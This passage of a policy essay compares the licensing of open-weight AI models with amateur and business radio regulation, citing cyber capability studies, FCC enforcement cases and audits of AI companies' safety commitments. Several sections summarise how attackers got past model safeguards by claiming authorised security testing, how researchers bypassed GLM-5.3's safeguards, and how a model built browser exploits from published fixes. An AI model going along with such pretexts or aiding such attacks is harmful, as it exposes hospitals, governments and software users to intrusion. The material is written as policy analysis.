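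Suppose the amateur's first penalty is a warning, equivalent to losing $100 in time and embarrassment. That is too little to deter the amateur, who carries on for an average of 20 evenings before anyone detects the violation, doing $2,000 of harm in total. The next penalty is a $1,000 fine, well above $400, so the amateur stops. Someone who exceeded the limit by mistake would have lost only the equivalent of $100.

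If the first penalty is a warning that costs the company $100,000, the expected cost of publishing the model is $80,000, and the company publishes it. The regulator will probably find out, but by then people will have copied the weights, and a heavier second penalty would come too late to prevent the $500 million of harm that may follow.

The regulator could instead set the first penalty above $2.5 million, which would deter a company that knew the odds. But that penalty would punish honest mistakes as severely as deliberate violations, and it would not stop a company that wrongly believed its model was safe. Many publishers could never pay for the full harm. Criminals are even harder to deter, because few could pay a $50 million fine and those without a release licence cannot have one revoked. The threat of prison may discourage some of them.

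Graduated sanctions could still work for routine duties, such as naming a parent model or filing incident reports on time. Publishers would break these rules fairly often, other developers could often notice, and the publisher could correct the mistake. For a single release that could do grave harm, the main protection has to come before publication. The amount of protection justified depends on the real size of the harm, which the example's $500 million figure does not indicate.

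### How far open models trail closed ones

The stakes depend partly on how soon anyone can download abilities that were recently available only from closed models. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

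AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

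AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI considers these tests a weaker basis for comparison than the short tasks because they used few networks. The networks also had no human defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

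Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a separate estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3. On an index of hacking ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The two estimates rely on different tests, so the longer figure does not mean that the gap has widened again.

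Closed models have improved a great deal since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, one might do the same in the first half of 2027, although AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would repeat such jumps. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's customers don't get that version, but anyone who downloaded an equally capable open model could probably disable its safeguards.

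### What attackers have done so far

Attackers have already used open-weight models in serious campaigns. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that four hacking groups had used AI between May and August, mostly versions of Anthropic's closed Claude but also DeepSeek models. One group compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). The groups got past the safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. Researchers could see which models they used because all four had left their servers open to the internet, so such a count would miss more careful groups.

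A second campaign began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group that combined a software framework for AI agents with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deep into two Latin American foreign ministries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had publicly confirmed these findings.

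The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) notes that the firm's researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. The increase may also have had other causes, such as new orders or more staff.

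All the victims in these cases were outsiders for the purposes of peer enforcement. But the cases do not show how much harm came from publishing weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so an attacker who used DeepSeek may never have downloaded the weights. And the four groups relied mainly on a closed model.

### How much risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. An open model adds little marginal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework also notes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unclear how much risk open models add compared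 with closed ones.

How much dangerous ability an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's release therefore added little ability compared with the Chinese models, but the three releases together may have added a lot compared with a world without open models. A regulator that compared each new model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases that it would have rejected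 as a single step.

A closed model is also a poor baseline if its safeguards stop most attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the groups that CrowdStrike studied did misuse Claude, so safeguards on closed models seem to make misuse harder without preventing it.

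### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

If open models reach a new level of hacking ability months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed models first. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete working exploits by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills, followed within about five months.

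But finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the fix, and publishing a fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the delay between publication and installation for the web browser Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes code changes before sending them to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these changes and up to 48 hours to find a way to attack the browser. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it.

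Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and sending them out faster. They don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall, but their results suggest that a head start is worth less if defenders use it to publish fixes that most users don't yet have.

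Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions how much the head start mattered. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected attacks to accelerate, but he didn't expect a sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely kept his position, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate a costly period of adjustment.

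One quiet month is weak evidence, since attackers need time to adopt new tools and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Lambert is right, though, that the prediction of unprecedented damage from this generation of open models is testable. The defence argument is also much weaker in biology because, as Amodei noted, a defence could take years.

### Measuring harm by tier of capability

The best evidence would show how much harm open models cause at each level of capability. For every serious incident, investigators would record which model the offender used, whether it ran on a private machine, and how much damage resulted. They could group the models by AISI's four levels of task difficulty. They would then have to compare the damage from each group with how often it is used, because people use weaker models far more often and would cause some incidents with them even if each use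 carried little risk.

Researchers would also have to estimate what offenders could have done without the open model. They could ask three groups of people with similar skills to attack a simulated network. The first group would have ordinary hacking tools, the second would also have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would have an open model without safeguards. If the third group did much better than the second, publication would be adding to what attackers can do. If the two did equally well, better account security at closed-model companies might prevent more harm than a release licence.

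The results could support a licence for the top tier only, or show that most of the damage came from models that any plausible threshold would exempt. They would be less informative about catastrophes. Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Even if developers published 20 top-tier models without a disaster, the chance of a disaster from each release could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a run of 20 safe releases would happen about one time in 20. Regulators could not responsibly wait for enough releases to estimate the risk more precisely, so they would have to judge the gravest risks from tests before publication.

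## How radio governs commercial users

Tests before publication would apply mostly to companies, because few others can train a model near the frontier. Amateur radio offers little direct guidance on how to govern companies, since it excludes them almost entirely. American radio law puts businesses under separate arrangements that depend much less on goodwill.

### The ban on making money

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the amateur service as one for people interested in radio "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest". Under the pecuniary-interest rule, an amateur may not transmit for pay or send messages in which the operator has a financial stake, including messages on behalf of an employer. An amateur may ask a friend on the air to pick up a pizza, but the pizzeria's owner may not take orders over amateur radio. Amateurs also may not regularly send messages that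 another radio service could reasonably carry, so a business can't avoid the pecuniary-interest rule by finding unpaid volunteers.

The exceptions are narrow. Teachers may draw their salaries while using a station in class. A club may pay someone to transmit Morse practice and news bulletins, but only if the station does so for at least 40 hours a week and publishes its schedule a month ahead. Amateurs may offer their used equipment for sale on the air, as long as they don't do it regularly.

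Since August 2010, employees with amateur licences have also been able to use amateur radio in emergency drills for their employers. A licensed nurse can, for example, help a hospital practise for a telephone outage. Drills not sponsored by a government body are limited to a total of one hour a week, except for two a year that may each last up to 72 hours. These limits keep a hospital from using drills as a free everyday radio service.

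The main reason for the rule is presumably that nobody pays for amateur frequencies, so a delivery firm could save money by moving its messages there. The firm would keep the whole saving, while everyone else on the band would have to put up with the crowding. A dispatcher with vans waiting would also be less patient than a hobbyist about giving way to other people's conversations.

Bustamante and colleagues offer an economic reason for reserving some spectrum for non-commercial use. They call amateur radio an "open-ended" service because nobody can specify in advance what its experiments and training will produce, or who should pay for them. A market may give such a service too little support, as it may with basic research. This uncertainty also makes the bands hard to defend against a company that can estimate the monetary value of its own plans.

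Enforcement can be as mild for an organisation as for an individual. In February 2021 a desert racing association in Odessa, Texas, received a warning for using the 2-metre amateur band at its events, according to ARRL's *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). ARRL did not specify the violation. The drivers may have lacked licences, or the association may have been using the band for its own business. In either case, it could have applied for a business channel.

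### What companies get instead

A company that needs radio has three main options. The table compares them with the amateur bands.

| Arrangement | Who holds the right | Who coordinates use | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur bands | People who pass an examination; no one has a frequency to themselves | Operators, with volunteer coordinators for repeaters | Other amateurs, then the FCC |
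| Shared business channels | A licensed organisation, usually alongside others | A coordinator certified by the FCC, before the licence is granted | The FCC, often after a complaint from another licensee |
| Auctioned frequencies | The winning bidder, exclusively within an area | The holder, inside its own network | The holder looks for interference and can call on the FCC |
| Unlicensed bands | Nobody; anyone may use a certified device | Designers of equipment, through technical standards | The FCC, mainly by policing manufacturers and sellers |

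Shared business channels come under Part 90 of the FCC's rules. For example, a taxi company that wants a channel for its drivers tells a coordinator where its antenna will stand, how powerful the transmitter will be and how many radios it will use. The coordinator checks these against existing licences, recommends a frequency and sends the application to the FCC, which normally grants a licence for ten years. The drivers take no examination, but they have to listen before transmitting because other firms may be on the same channel. The company also has to transmit a call sign.

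For most business channels, the FCC won't accept an application without a coordinator's recommendation, while coordination is optional for amateur repeaters. The legal basis is the Communications Amendments Act of 1982, which also gave amateur monitors their official role. Businesses can usually choose among several certified coordinators, which charge fees and compete for customers.

Mobile phone companies need frequencies to themselves, because a network serving millions of people can't wait for other users to finish transmitting. Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences in 1993, and one auction that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion. Winners have to build a network by set deadlines but may lease or sell their rights. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Clears Slate of Spectrum Items, Including Proposal to Expand Direct-to-Device* that the FCC moved ahead with another auction in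 October 2026.

Auctions replaced what Bustamante and colleagues call "beauty contests", in which officials compared the applicants' merits. Critics argue that the highest bidder may not offer the most social value, and that the price works like a tax on building networks. An exclusive licence also gives its holder a valuable privilege to protect, as Wheeler said of broadcasters.

In unlicensed bands, the FCC regulates companies mainly by requiring their devices to be certified. Two disputes tested how companies behave when they can profit from frequencies or exemptions they did not pay for.

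### HobbyKing and the amateur exemption

Amateurs may use transmitters that the FCC has never certified. HobbyKing, an online shop for model aircraft, sold transmitters that send live video from a drone to its pilot. It tried to use the amateur exemption to defend selling them to the general public.

ARRL's laboratory ordered two of the drone transmitters for delivery to an American address and tested them. Only one of the seven channels was in the amateur band, according to ARRL's *FCC Reaffirms Nearly $3 Million Fine for Marketing Unauthorized Drone Transmitters* (2021). Others were on frequencies used for satellite navigation and for the radar transponders that let air traffic controllers track aircraft. In January 2017 ARRL complained to the FCC that the equipment was "blatantly illegal at multiple levels".

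The FCC warned HobbyKing about two transmitter models in 2016. After further complaints, it opened a second investigation in 2017 and found 65 uncertified models on the company's website, including one named in the warning. Twelve could transmit in bands reserved for the federal government. HobbyKing argued that no rule specifically covered "versatile" equipment, meaning devices that work both inside and outside the amateur bands.

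The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) rejected this argument because the exemption covers only equipment that works solely on amateur frequencies. Otherwise, any manufacturer could avoid certification by adding one amateur channel to a product. The FCC calculated the fine as follows.

| Violation | Number | Fine for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling uncertified models | 50 | $12,250 | $612,500 |
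| Selling uncertified models that seriously threatened public safety | 15 | $147,290 | $2,209,350 |
| Failing to answer investigators fully | 2 | $19,639 | $39,278 |
| All violations | | | $2,861,128 |

The FCC normally starts at $7,000 for each uncertified model, which would have come to $455,000 for HobbyKing's 65 models. It increased the amounts because HobbyKing had sold such equipment for a long time and had deliberately offered models that could never have been certified. The 15 most dangerous models account for 77% of the fine. HobbyKing said it had stopped selling the 65 models but promised only its "best efforts" to avoid selling other illegal ones, which the FCC considered insufficient.

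HobbyKing also claimed that answering all the FCC's questions would have violated the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The FCC replied that companies do not have that right. A regulator can therefore require a company to provide records that an individual might lawfully withhold. But the Communications Act generally requires the FCC to warn an unlicensed business before fining it, whereas the FCC can fine a licensee for a first violation. Licensing can thus make enforcement faster, as well as giving the regulator a licence to revoke.

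Collecting the fine was slow. The FCC reaffirmed it in June 2021, and the government sued for it in a federal court in Oregon in April 2022, according to DroneDJ's *HobbyKing illegal drone transmitter sales case goes to court* (2022). The suit came more than five years after ARRL's complaint.

ARRL could investigate HobbyKing's transmitters because they were sold openly, and outside researchers can likewise examine a published AI model. An exemption for hobbyists or researchers who publish models would also attract companies with products to sell. A regulator could follow the FCC and decide who qualifies based on what a model can do, regardless of how its publisher describes it.

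### Mobile operators on Wi-Fi's frequencies

The second dispute involved much larger companies. In 2015 Qualcomm and several mobile operators were preparing to use LTE-U, a form of 4G that works in the unlicensed 5-gigahertz band, which Wi-Fi already used. A Wi-Fi device checks for a pause before it transmits, while LTE-U equipment transmitted in bursts and left gaps for other devices. It adjusted the gaps to the traffic it detected, so if it failed to detect a nearby Wi-Fi network, it could keep interrupting that network's transmissions.

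The rules gave Wi-Fi users little protection. Kelley Drye's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices* notes that unlicensed devices must accept harmful interference. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) adds that when the FCC certifies a new device for sale, it does not consider whether the device will coexist well with others.

Both sides had money at stake. Cable companies used Wi-Fi to compete with mobile operators, as Computerworld New Zealand's *Can Wi-Fi, LTE-U live together* explains. Technology chiefs from Comcast and other cable companies told the FCC that LTE-U had bypassed the usual process for setting standards and would "substantially degrade" Wi-Fi, according to Next TV's *Wi-Fi Alliance Releases LTE-U Testing Plan*. In New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan*, consumer advocates warned that mobile operators could gain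 by making Wi-Fi worse, because customers would then pay for mobile data to replace Wi-Fi that had cost them little or nothing.

The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group that certifies Wi-Fi products, offered to develop a test that both sides could accept. Wi-Fi Alliance (2015) announced a first workshop that November, with Google and Broadcom attending alongside Qualcomm, Ericsson and Verizon. The work took almost a year and came close to stalling. Microsoft, which supported the plan, complained that LTE-U's backers were still raising objections, but expected the programme to be ready almost twice as fast as any other in the Alliance's history.

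Meanwhile, Qualcomm was testing equipment with Verizon and T-Mobile. According to RCR Wireless News' *LTE-U coexistence test plan pushed back to September*, the companies needed temporary FCC permission even for these trials and did not expect to publish the results. An agreed test in an independent laboratory would give their rivals better evidence than the companies' assurances.

Fair sharing basically meant that LTE-U should disturb a Wi-Fi network no more than another Wi-Fi network would. Suppose two Wi-Fi networks share a channel, each carrying 50 megabits a second, and a tester replaces one with an LTE-U station. If the remaining network still carries about 50, the station is sharing fairly. If it drops to 20, the manufacturer has to change the design. A real test plan has to repeat this comparison at different distances and signal strengths, and much of the argument was about which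 conditions to test.

On 21 September 2016 the Wi-Fi Alliance published the plan, which dozens of companies from both sides had helped write, according to its *Multi-industry effort completed to ensure fair sharing of spectrum* (2016). New America's Michael Calabrese welcomed the plan but found the reported compromises alarming. According to TelecomTV's *WiFi and LTE will get along fine, apparently*, the FCC said it was pleased with the progress and would keep watching.

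On 22 February 2017 the FCC certified the first LTE-U devices, made by Ericsson and Nokia. In its announcement, the FCC repeated that coexistence was not a legal requirement but mentioned that the devices had passed the industry's tests.

### Why the rivals kept to the test

The FCC's position was probably decisive, although it never made the test compulsory. No company could sell an LTE-U device without FCC certification. RCR Wireless News' *Wi-Fi Alliance completes LTE-U/Wi-Fi coexistence plan* reports that WifiForward, a group that includes the cable industry, expected the FCC to approve only devices that had passed the test. A manufacturer that skipped it would have risked delay, and perhaps a binding rule that suited it less. Band plans get some of their force from the FCC in the same way.

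The companies also had their own reasons to enforce the norm. Cable companies would lose customers if LTE-U slowed their Wi-Fi, so they were willing to pay engineers to look for problems. They could measure the slowdown and identify the manufacturer responsible. Slower Wi-Fi would also hurt mobile operators, because their customers' phones relied on it at home and at work.

One successful agreement cannot show which of these conditions was essential. There was also little strain on the test after 2017, because operators soon turned to LAA, a competing technology that listens before transmitting, as Wi-Fi does. If LTE-U had become common and congested networks had made cheating profitable, the rivals might have needed a binding rule.

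### Companies that want amateur frequencies

A company that cannot use a band under the present rules can ask the regulator to change them. Amateurs have lost frequencies this way. In 1958 the FCC created the Citizens Band channels near 27 MHz from part of an amateur band, and in 1988 it reassigned 220–222 MHz to mobile radio, as the delivery company UPS had sought.

The most prominent current request comes from NextNav, which wants the FCC to reorganise the 902–928 MHz band. The company already operates there and would use the band for a ground-based backup to GPS and for 5G broadband. Amateurs also use these frequencies, but only as secondary users, so primary users have priority.

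Amateurs have powerful allies because utilities use the band to read their meters. In July 2026 a committee of state utility regulators unanimously urged the FCC to block the plan, warning that utilities might have to change more than 160 million electricity, gas and water meters at a cost of up to $100 billion. The House Appropriations Committee had also put a provision in a spending bill to stop the FCC from working on the plan, according to *NARUC Telecom Committee Opposes NextNav's 900 MHz Plan, FCC Pole Preemption Authority* (Athey, 2026).

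NextNav's plan was still before the FCC at the end of November, when the International Association of Fire Chiefs dropped its opposition and asked for more testing. *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review* (Keith, 2026) describes the proposed broadband business as potentially lucrative. SpaceX wants the FCC to consider satellite service in the spectrum NextNav is seeking. Neenan noted that the FCC did not act on SpaceX's request at its October meeting.

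In 2025 AST SpaceMobile, a Texas company whose satellites connect directly to ordinary phones, was seeking permission to send control signals to a planned fleet of more than 200 satellites on amateur frequencies between 430 and 440 MHz. It did not want to serve customers on those frequencies, but amateurs still objected. The range includes 435–438 MHz, where Part 97 allows amateur satellites and amateurs often listen for very weak signals from space. Short control signals take up much less capacity than phone calls, but so many satellites could still disturb those amateurs.

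Under a tiered release licence, companies would have similar reasons to lobby over the boundaries between tiers. A laboratory whose next model fell just above a threshold could save months by getting the threshold raised. The utilities in the NextNav dispute can estimate what a change would cost them and pay lawyers to oppose it. But the people a more dangerous model might harm don't yet know that it would affect them, so a regulator would need some other way to take their interests into account.

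### Business rules for companies that publish models

Part 90 suits AI companies better than the amateur rules do. It licenses an organisation without examining the employees who use the radios, but for most channels it first requires a recommendation from an outside expert. A release licence could likewise require a company to have its model assessed by a government-certified evaluator. The amateur-style examination could then be limited to independent developers, or dropped.

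Copying Part 90's competing coordinators for AI would be riskier. A radio coordinator who recommends an overcrowded channel will soon get complaints from the firms already using it. An AI evaluator could win customers by being lenient, and no one might notice until a model it had approved caused serious harm. The regulator would have to repeat some of the evaluators' tests itself, or assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose.

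A pecuniary-interest rule would be even harder to apply to AI models. It works on the amateur bands because the FCC wants to keep the operator's messages non-commercial. But an unpaid hobbyist can publish a model that a criminal then uses, or that a hosting company earns millions from. A lighter rule for unpaid publishers might still be fair, since they can't afford the tests that a company can, but being unpaid could not be the only condition. A company could also avoid testing a derivative model by asking a volunteer to publish it.

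The LTE-U agreement is more encouraging, because it shows that competitors can accept a common test without a law requiring it. Publishers of the strongest open-weight models are as easy to identify as Ericsson and Nokia were, and a regulator could check whether they had run an agreed set of tests. But the United States has no certification step for open-weight models that could pressure a company to take part. A dangerous release also does less direct damage to competitors than LTE-U threatened to do to cable companies.

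AI companies have been quickest to investigate one another when their own business was at risk. Anthropic counted the fraudulent accounts that it said Chinese laboratories had used to copy its models, because it could see the accounts and stood to lose customers. It would have less commercial reason to investigate whether a rival had tested a model for biological risks. For safety tests, a regulator would therefore have to apply much of the pressure that cable companies applied in the LTE-U dispute.

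## How AI companies behave under voluntary rules

Regulators could apply less pressure if AI companies kept their safety promises without it. Companies have made many of these promises since 2023, and researchers have checked how well they kept some of them. The record is poor among companies that publish weights, and it looks worse among developers who build software on those weights. However, most of the studies measure what companies and developers write down rather than what they do.

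### What publishers promised and disclosed

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each company met them in what it had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, met 13%.

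Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, all of which publish open weights. A company that plans to publish a model has less reason to guard its weights, but someone who steals them before the company has tested the model can bypass every check on release.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and describing security measures in detail can help intruders. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other signatories averaged 41%. Peer influence may explain the difference, but so may company size, because the members are mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to work on safety.

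At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

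Six more companies, including the open-weight publishers Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had promised a framework but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed the pledge.

Two other audits cover more of the open-weight publishers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about the training, testing and use of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 41 in a year, though the researchers had also changed the indicators. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

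| Audit | All companies | Companies that publish open weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Average 53% | Meta 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Stability AI 37% |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Median 18% | Meta 21%, Nvidia 16%; none from Mistral or Z.ai |
| Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | Average 41 out of 100 | IBM 95; DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 |
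| Safety practices (Future of Life Institute) | C+ to F | Meta D+, Z.ai and Alibaba D-, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

IBM's score shows that a company can publish weights and also be open about how it made them. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, as IBM does, disclosed considerably more than the others. Their customers probably ask for this information before they buy, which gives these companies some commercial incentive to follow the norm.

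The grades in the last row are partly a result of publishing weights. One indicator rewards companies for protecting their safeguards against further training, which a company can hardly do once other people have the weights. The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, so a company without a framework may still face rules. They did not grade Moonshot, whose model now leads the open-weight field.

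The best-rated companies have also backed away from voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That is understandable for each company, but if every company waits for the others, none will pause.

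Documentation of individual models follows a similar pattern. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had a model card (a page describing the model), and 376 of the cards contained safety information, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The count relied on keywords, so a passing mention could qualify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined ten leading open models from 2025. Six came with at least a sentence or two on how the developer selected the training data, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone trains the safeguards away.

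In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways to adapt safety testing to open weights. They then reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Publishers thus tend to follow norms they can meet by writing a paragraph and neglect those that require experiments.

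### Licence terms that disappear

Publishers pass their rules on to users through copyright licences. Some AI licences forbid uses such as surveillance or disinformation, and they commonly require software that includes the model to carry the same terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how often software keeps those terms. They took about 9,100 popular models from Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python programs that load them, and found 136,375 software projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the files of the projects that load it.

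The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 85% of these conflicts, a model with AI-specific restrictions ended up in a project whose licence allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of links from such models led to a project with the same kind of licence. Jewitt and colleagues call this loss of terms "license drift".

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Two other sets of compatibility rules found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links, though at least one lacks rules for AI-specific licences. Many of the programs may download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, in which case their developers may not be redistributing it and may have no obligations under its licence. The researchers also did not check whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. Their results do show that people who read only a project's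 licence will usually not learn about the model's restrictions.

Developers also neglect much simpler duties. A permissive licence typically requires only that people who pass on the work include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with such licences did not include the text. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both the text and a notice. Even when a model had both, software that used it kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

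Yet 74% of the GitHub projects in the same audit included both items for their own code. GitHub's users conventionally put the licence in a separate file, while Hugging Face's users usually just name it on the model card. Developers seem to follow the norm where the website makes it routine. Without any new law, Hugging Face could probably improve compliance by refusing uploads that lack a licence file.

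### Composer 2 and the missing name

Most missing notices attract no attention, but Cursor's did. Cursor, an American company that makes software for writing code, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* and *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a developer then found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" in Cursor's programming interface, so nobody needed a provenance test to identify the original model.

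K2.5's licence let most people use the model freely, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently on its user interface. The technology blog WhyOps put Cursor's revenue at about eight times the revenue threshold, but Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2".

On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, he said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot congratulated Cursor the same day and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI in an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss"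 not to mention Kimi in the announcement. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

These statements confirm where the model came from and that Moonshot approved, but not whether the partnership replaced the duty to display Kimi's name, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. Publicity led to a confirmation within a day of the launch, faster than most FCC letters get results. But the discovery depended on a careless label, and Moonshot had more to gain from a prominent customer than from a dispute. The argument was also entirely about credit, and the display clause did not require Cursor to test whether its further training had weakened the model's safeguards.

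### Operator classes written by companies

K2.5's licence sorts its users into two grades, much as amateur radio sorts operators into classes. Other publishers have written similar thresholds.

| Model | Who crosses the threshold | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Companies selling hosted access, with over $20 million in revenue over twelve months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
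| Meta's Llama 3 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Ask Meta for a separate licence |

Under these licences, a company takes on duties as it grows, whereas radio amateurs gain privileges by showing competence. The arrangement takes little administration because a company knows its own revenue and a hobbyist is exempt without having to apply or take a test. It also lets publishers treat large and small users differently while keeping their models open to both.

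However, these classes mainly protect the publisher. Meta's threshold affects its largest competitors, and Moonshot's terms bring it credit or income. A publisher can waive a duty for a business partner or rewrite it for the next release. Between K2.5 and K3, Moonshot cut the revenue threshold for hosting companies to a twelfth and made their duty heavier.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a company with three employees could publish a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems. A government could base safety duties on the model's capability and use the company's size to decide who pays for the tests.

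### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

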